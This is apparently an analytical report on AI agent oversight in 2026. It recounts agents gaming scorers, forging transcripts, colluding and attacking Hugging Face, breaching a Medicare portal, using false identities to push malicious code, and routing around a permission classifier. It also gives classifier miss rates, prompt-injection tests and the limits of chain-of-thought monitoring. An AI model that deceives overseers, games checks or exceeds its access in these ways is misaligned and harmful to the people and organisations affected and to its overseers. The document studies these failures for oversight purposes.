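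A person sets the goal in all three systems, so all three fit Drexler's description of workflows that organise task-focused behaviour. However, the goal leaves more to the model's interpretation in the second and third. "Clear" could mean pay or settle every dispute first, and the model's interpretation affects whether the supplier is paid for boxes it never delivered. These two systems receive the same sentence, but the range of steps available to them differs greatly.

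None of these is a fully integrated agent, because each still separates a learned model from a scaffold. The command-line agent has the same boundary between the two as the tool-calling loop, but that boundary restricts the model much less because shell commands can do so many different things.

An AI system's authority to act is separate from its freedom to choose. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a researcher's account of a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, proposes four questions for telling when a system's advice has become an act: can the system change something outside itself, does it choose the means, would the result be hard to undo, and does the result matter for people, their rights, resources, institutions or trust? If the answer to all four is yes, the system has "delegated executable authority".

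The bounded service does not meet the first condition, because its recommendation moves no money. The other two systems can meet all four, at least for payments the clerk doesn't have to approve. A fixed workflow that automatically paid every matching invoice would have authority, so it would meet the first condition. It would not meet the second, because its programmers had already chosen the means and left it almost no freedom to choose.

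The reverse can happen with the bounded service. If the clerk stops reading the documents and accepts every recommendation, the model's output in effect determines which suppliers are paid, though the clerk still holds the authority to pay. A table of who formally controls each decision would not reveal this change. The firm would have to check how often the clerk disagrees with the recommendations and whether the clerk notices deliberately inserted mistakes.

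### One model in two scaffolds

Results for GPT-6 Astra show how much a scaffold can still matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, compares the same model in two scaffolds.

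The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to shorten long conversations through compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

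| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6%, for $48,090 | 98.4%, for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best and come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort to 80.5 at low effort. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Preserved reasoning may therefore explain only part of the gain.

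OpenAI had described the likely causes in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). The official harness it tested discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once that record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a gap in the same direction.

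The choice of model mattered at least as much. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, and Astra, the newer model, scored about 55 points higher in the same kind of scaffold. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter added about 37 more. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level. A defender of Drexler could fairly cite these results as evidence that performance depends on the whole system and not on the model alone.

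But the scores measure how well a system plays, not which part of it makes the choices. In both harnesses the model works out the goal, plans ahead and selects each move, while the game fixes which actions are possible. The Provider Adapter can raise the score by dozens of points by changing how much of its earlier work the model can use, but the model still chooses every move. To learn how much it matters which part makes the choices, researchers would have to give some of them to another part, for example by having ordinary code select some of the steps, while keeping the memory settings the same.

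The Provider Adapter, the harness with the higher scores, also leaves people less to read, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning it preserves. In the Standard harness, people can see the notes that the model carries forward, though Astra often wrote them in a shorthand it had made up for the game, such as `retract10 to2`.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth compared the predictions with what happened in the game. The finished system had several specialised components with narrow jobs, much as in Drexler's 2019 model. But Astra had designed all of them during the game, and its output determined when each one ran.

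## March to August 2026: whether approving each action works

A permission gate lets people stop an action even when a model has chosen every step leading up to it. Coding agents have usually asked their users to approve commands one at a time. In 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people respond to these requests in Claude Code, and in August it began to make a second model the default approver.

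### Ways to handle a tool call

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of Claude Code's documentation, describes several ways to handle a tool call before it runs. Users can also add their own rules or isolate the agent in a sandbox.

| Setting | What happens to a shell command | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Claude Code asks the user before running most commands | Frequent interruptions |
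| Allow rules | Commands that match a pattern chosen by the user run without a prompt | A broad pattern can cover almost anything |
| Sandbox | The command runs where it can reach only certain files and networks | Users have to configure each new capability |
| Bypass mode | Nearly every command runs without a prompt | Very little protection |
| Auto mode | A second model, called the classifier, allows or blocks the command | The classifier makes mistakes |

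A sandbox can limit the damage from a command that the classifier wrongly allows, and a deny rule blocks a command in every mode. Anthropic says that Claude Code enforces the rules itself, so instructions in the model's prompt cannot change what Claude Code permits.

Allow rules are often broader than they look. A user who is tired of approving test runs might allow every command that starts with `python`, which lets the agent run almost any program the model can write. With this rule, the command-line agent in the accounts department could submit a batch of payments without anyone's approval.

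### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests as they see more of them.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user will approve those 97, and Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe. Users' settings are better evidence. In June, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

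Independent surveys also found that many people approve actions without checking them closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

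Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to do so than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which is relevant because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

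Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, which may make people look more careful than they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports involved both.

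### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew that this was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if they did.

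The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers blocked and how many only the classifier blocked. The other two numbers in this table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. The shortfall suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

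The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's figures.

The experiment may still exaggerate how careless people are with their own work, because testers who approved the command had no files or customers to lose. However, knowing about the evaluation could have made some testers more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this experiment, even though blocking every command would have scored 100%.

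People did better in an experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants asked to approve each action individually saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and blocked 59.6% of the seven actions. This rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the actions were different from Anthropic's dangerous commands.

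Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own modes and may have used each for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

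### How the classifier judges a call

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the classifier as a research preview on 24 March. Anthropic's engineering report from that month explains how the system handles a tool call.

Claude Code first allows actions that use tools on a safe list, such as those for reading and searching files. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo them using version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

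The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a dangerous action, and text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. A separate detector scans tool results for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and is told to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons through it before deciding. In tests on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through.

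| Dangerous actions tested in March | Number | Missed by the first stage | Missed by both stages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% represents only about nine actions. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

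In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and Claude might then force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't clearly authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

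Even a low miss rate matters when an agent attempts many dangerous actions. If the classifier blocks each dangerous command with probability 0.89, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69.

Misses are unlikely to be fully independent. If all ten commands come from the same misunderstanding, the classifier may block or miss them all, and the chance that at least one gets through falls towards 11%. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how long an agent can keep trying. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, though, at least one of ten independent commands would almost certainly get through.

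### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic sells the product and designed or commissioned all the tests of the classifier described so far. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they call the first independent evaluation. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the permitted target, the extent of the change or the level of risk unclear. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared these with what the user had authorised.

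Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. Even among the 160 that did, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately tested ambiguous requests. The results do confirm Anthropic's finding that the classifier has trouble judging consent.

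They also show that an agent can get around the gate without trying to evade it. When the usual command-line program for a cleanup task was missing, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state. The edits had much the same effect as running the program, but the classifier did not check them.

*Ajar* (2026), which measures how much freedom different defences leave an agent, tested calls that the user's own message asked for, and auto mode allowed all of them. This follows from treating the user's messages as the source of authority, but it leaves less protection for someone who pastes in instructions without understanding them. Anthropic's August post describes an exception called "hard denies", which covers actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination.

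Neither a person nor a classifier can always tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build files and recompile a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another, where `clean` is defined differently, it deletes the source code and its history.

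They built Caper, a system that runs each command inside an isolated copy of the project and shows its effects to a model, which decides whether to keep or undo them. In tests with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary-looking tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and at least 35.3% with the existing systems. Their version of auto mode used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its results don't measure Anthropic's product. Caper can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, so it cuts off the network to prevent them. It could test a script that edits invoices, but it couldn't make a real payment and then reverse it.

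Anthropic commissioned two outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions and told Anthropic about some of the successful ones. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen.

Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so most of the protection in this test came from the models rather than the classifier.

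In a reply to Anthropic, a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a program that secretly sends out all the data it can reach. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

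### Judging the plan or the action

In Drexler's open agency model, the main human decision is which plan to choose, while in manual mode it is whether to approve each action. People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

A user sees far fewer plans than commands, and a plan describes the intended work in ordinary language. But the 39% doesn't show that people are better at noticing dangerous plans than dangerous commands. Rejecting a plan in Claude Code can simply mean asking for changes, which a user may want for reasons unrelated to safety. To compare the two, researchers would need to insert dangerous steps into plans, as Anthropic inserted dangerous commands into prompts.

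Reviewing a plan also catches different problems from reviewing individual actions. Suppose the accounts agent proposes to pay every invoice that matches its purchase order. The clerk can object that it should check the delivery notes too, which would prevent a class of mistakes. But the clerk can't learn from the plan that invoice 2291 lists more boxes than the supplier delivered, so someone or something has to examine that invoice to catch the problem.

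Refusing one action may also leave the agent's plan unchanged. If a user blocks a command that deletes a folder, the agent may look for another way to delete it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach.

People can decide even earlier, by writing rules before the agent starts work, but this protects them only if they are willing to rule some actions out. In Yan's experiment, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the assigned tasks, or 39.6%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions.

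Claude Code's plan mode partly resembles an open agency. Claude explores the project and writes a plan, which the user can edit before Claude changes any source files. However, Claude normally presents only one plan, without rival proposals or differently trained critics. When the user approves the plan, the first option offered is to continue in auto mode, where the classifier checks the actions and the user has reviewed only the plan. Approving the plan doesn't fix the later tool calls in advance, whereas CaMeL's program does.

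### When a model approves another model's actions

The classifier resembles one of Drexler's bounded services. It receives limited information, evaluates one action and returns a decision, and it can't carry out the task itself. It also doesn't get tired. Drexler recommended this kind of separate critic. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, which follows his advice to limit the information each component receives.

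The classifier's training is less independent. By default, Claude Code uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier, so one Anthropic model usually checks another. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, most sessions use the agent's own model instead. The classifier may then miss the same problems as the agent, even though it receives different information. Users can now choose another model as the classifier.

Changing the approver also changes what happens after a refusal. In manual mode, a person who sees a dangerous request may realise that the agent has misunderstood the task, and can stop it. In auto mode, the refusal normally goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer method, and the user may never look at the session. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around the block, but the agent may not follow that instruction.

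Sending every refusal to a person wouldn't necessarily be safer. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions and correctly passed all seven unauthorised ones to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.

### Auto mode becomes the default

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions for individual subscribers and small teams. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it.

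The best argument for the change is that many people weren't reviewing commands carefully, and others had turned the prompts off. The classifier gives those users a check they didn't have before. Auto mode also sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit almost any program, so commands that had skipped review now reach the classifier.

The change is harder to defend for people who did review each command carefully. In its March report, Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backwards for them and said it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." In August the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A default mainly affects users who don't change their settings, and some of them may not know that their work is high-stakes.

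Anthropic also has a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. It says that auto mode makes its models more practical for jobs lasting hours, and that business users who adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose auto mode, so the difference may partly reflect how they differ from other users. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the safety results wrong, but it is a good reason for an independent group to repeat the experiment with developers working on their own projects.

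In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps for the same groups of customers. By late November, its documentation listed auto mode as the normal starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, including sessions that customers run through other cloud providers. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data, and for automated runs with no user present. In an automated run, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

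With fewer approval prompts, people are more likely to find out what an agent did only after it has finished, if they check at all. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

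## July 2026 onwards: what action logs revealed, and when

When nobody approves an agent's actions beforehand, people rely on the action log to find out what it did. In the summer of 2026, agents run internally by OpenAI and a British government institute took hostile actions against outside people and organisations. Both operators had detailed records, but how much these helped depended on who read them, how soon, and what people could still undo by then.

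### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work so it could measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes and did not intend them to reach the internet or one another.

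Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials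 and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date | What staff at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board |
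| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
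| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity again | Responders investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Even its eventual discovery that it was responsible depended partly on luck. Willison pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

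The agents had regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert that led to the discovery. Their attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July. When OpenAI understood what had happened, it could still stop further tests, delete the accounts the agents had created and rebuild its own systems. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but nobody could take back the copied code and data.

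The records were much more useful for working out what had happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow the group from early requests for help to organised attempts to fool the software that scored the tests. They found that one agent had sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

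### What the attack means for the argument about collusion

In 2019, Drexler argued that developers could readily prevent AI systems from colluding, because collusion depends on conditions they can choose. This incident met most of the conditions he thought would make collusion easier. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had the same aim of getting a passing score on an impossible task. The message board gave them a shared memory and let them see one another's work.

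The agents met all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion except that there be few systems. Having many agents helped the group, because some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to find out how the scorer worked and left the results for the others. A single agent could not have run such an experiment and then used what it learned. Drexler also expected collusion to be harder when one defector could ruin the scheme. One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but the attack didn't depend on it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

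Drexler has a good reply, because the incident did not test the arrangement he described, in which proposers and critics have different training, information and objectives. The agents were mostly copies of one model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate with other agents, and none of them had the job of finding and reporting misconduct.

However, Drexler also expected good engineering to produce the conditions that prevent collusion. OpenAI intended to isolate its agents, but the isolation failed. It ran many copies of one model to measure that model, and it trained the model to collaborate because collaboration is useful. The incident therefore counts against his expectation that developers would create those conditions, but it doesn't show whether the conditions would work. The few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, which suggests that adding a second model from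 the same company is not enough if it has the same task and nobody asks it to act as a critic.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), another internal OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

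OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, by searching through billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach.

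OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). At a parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thought it better to warn people with partial information.

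Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The victim apparently hadn't noticed anything, which is a strong argument for keeping logs. But the weakness remained open for 88 days to anyone else who found it, and more than a third of that time passed after OpenAI knew about the breach. Faster monitoring at OpenAI would not have shortened that part of the delay.

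Outsiders can check more of what agents did when they have their own record. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) of *Fortune* wrote that unnamed OpenAI employees had known about the incident for weeks, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

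### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stopped its own incident much faster. In July it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents could use the internet, and the developers' cyber filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

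In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

These actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. Over the following days, staff used automated scans and their own reading of the transcripts to find the other cases. They worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there, but they could not unsend the messages it had already sent to real people.

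The maintainer protected the project by reviewing the agent's code before accepting it. AISI's monitoring raised an alert only after the agent had proposed the code. In Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but they were answering a long series of prompts in a test environment, while the maintainer was responsible for the project and was judging a stranger's change to it. AISI warned that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

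The agents also left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI had started these runs separately, so this was another case of agents sharing work through a channel no developer had designed for that purpose.

### A program inside a log entry

A log that records every call can still leave out much of what an agent did, because a single call may contain a whole program. Suppose the accounts agent runs a script to pay a folder of invoices. The log entry contains the script and perhaps a final line such as "42 invoices processed". To learn which suppliers received money, and how much, the clerk would have to work out from the script what it did with each invoice, or check the bank's records.

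The gap is larger when a program keeps running after the call ends. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents left a program on the company's servers that continued to fetch and run new commands. The log entry for starting the program could not include those commands because they did not exist yet.

Records of effects can fill some of this gap. In both the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, ordinary security tools that watch networks and accounts raised the alert that led people to the agents, and nobody was reading the tool calls at the time. A firm could have its bank report every payment the accounts agent makes, whatever program the agent used.

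### More than anyone can read

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined often contained many millions of tokens each. Even if the average were only two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, or nearly two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work.

They therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. These agents missed a lot of data when preparing one chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summarised a dishonest code submission without making clear that it was malicious.

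The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. The model checking the record may share faults with the models that produced it, a weakness also found in an open agency where one model fills several roles.

OpenAI's wider search for similar incidents is far larger. Information Age reports that the company said, the week before the Australian hearing, that its models were helping to review about 50 petabytes of data using some 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few companies that use agents could afford a search on this scale.

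The log may also be wrong. The agents assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they put a lot of work into falsifying them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they noted that better forgeries would be harder to detect. OpenAI, however, wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the researchers received, or if OpenAI had not observed these cases. Neither report explains the difference.

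Ordinary software faults can do similar damage. In November 2025, OpenAI misconfigured one of its services and lost some entries from the audit logs it provides to business customers. Its alerts did not cover a drop in the number of log entries, so the missing entries looked like a lack of activity. OpenAI learned of the problem in February 2026 from a customer complaint.

### What an action was for

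A tool call records what an agent did but not why. If the accounts agent copies the supplier list to another folder, it may be making a backup, preparing a report or preparing to leak the list. The log entry could be identical in all three cases.

People can disagree about agents' purpose even when they have far more evidence than the tool calls. OpenAI concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues thought the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. Hiding the answers better would help if agents were trying to steal them, but would do little about agents trying to fool the scorer.

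Hugging Face, which had its own logs but not the agents' reasoning, reached a more charitable view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he thought it had been finding out what it could do. In AISI's case, the investigators could not say how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. It may have treated some of them as characters in the exercise. That would matter for judging the model, though the effect on the maintainer was the same either way.

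A model's written reasoning can help show why it acted. Reasoning models produce text, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and developers can store this text with the tool calls. The chains of thought in the Hugging Face records were unusually revealing. According to OpenAI, the models were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents wrote about fooling an automated scorer and never, in the cases they saw, about fooling people, which the tool calls alone would not have shown.

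The agents also made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even while they worked to disguise their actions. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. If a developer rewarded reasoning for looking innocent, a model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior.

If a model writes "we could craft a fake log" in this text, that is reason to investigate, but a model may have such a plan without writing it down. The 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, described earlier, showed that models can explain an answer without mentioning what actually influenced it. Newer models may also write in ways that people find hard to follow. GPT-6 Astra used shorthand in its notes during ARC Prize's games, though those notes were separate from its private reasoning.

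Access to the reasoning is limited too. Hugging Face could not read it during the attack because OpenAI held it. Even afterwards, OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts.

### The best case for logs

OpenAI provided the best evidence for the value of logs when it later ran its newer monitoring system on the events of July. It concluded that the system, which uses models to read other models' reasoning and tool calls, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI had used such monitoring mainly for its employees' coding agents and much less for research runs. On this account, the records contained enough information to prevent the breach, but nobody had set up a monitor to read them in time.

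Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has a reviewer that examines tool calls that need extra permissions. OpenAI also tested this reviewer on recorded runs, and in early experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. With the reviewer in place, the log would have been used to decide which actions to allow.

The records also helped OpenAI look for causes. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but instead gained access to the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model. Someone who knew only that agents had broken into Hugging Face could have repaired the sandbox without learning that training had encouraged this behaviour.

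OpenAI ran these tests itself, when it already knew what to look for. It is also far from certain that an earlier alert would have stopped the attack. People received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but they let the tests continue after the first and restarted them two days after the second.

For this reason, a change in OpenAI's procedures may matter more than the better monitor. Previously, responders seem to have needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

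Detecting a problem within an hour would have been useful in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code in one place to administrator-level control of several systems. It would be too slow for a bank transfer that settles in seconds. The accounts firm could make its log more useful by holding all payments until the evening, so that someone who spots a mistake in the afternoon can still cancel the payment.

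### What the law requires

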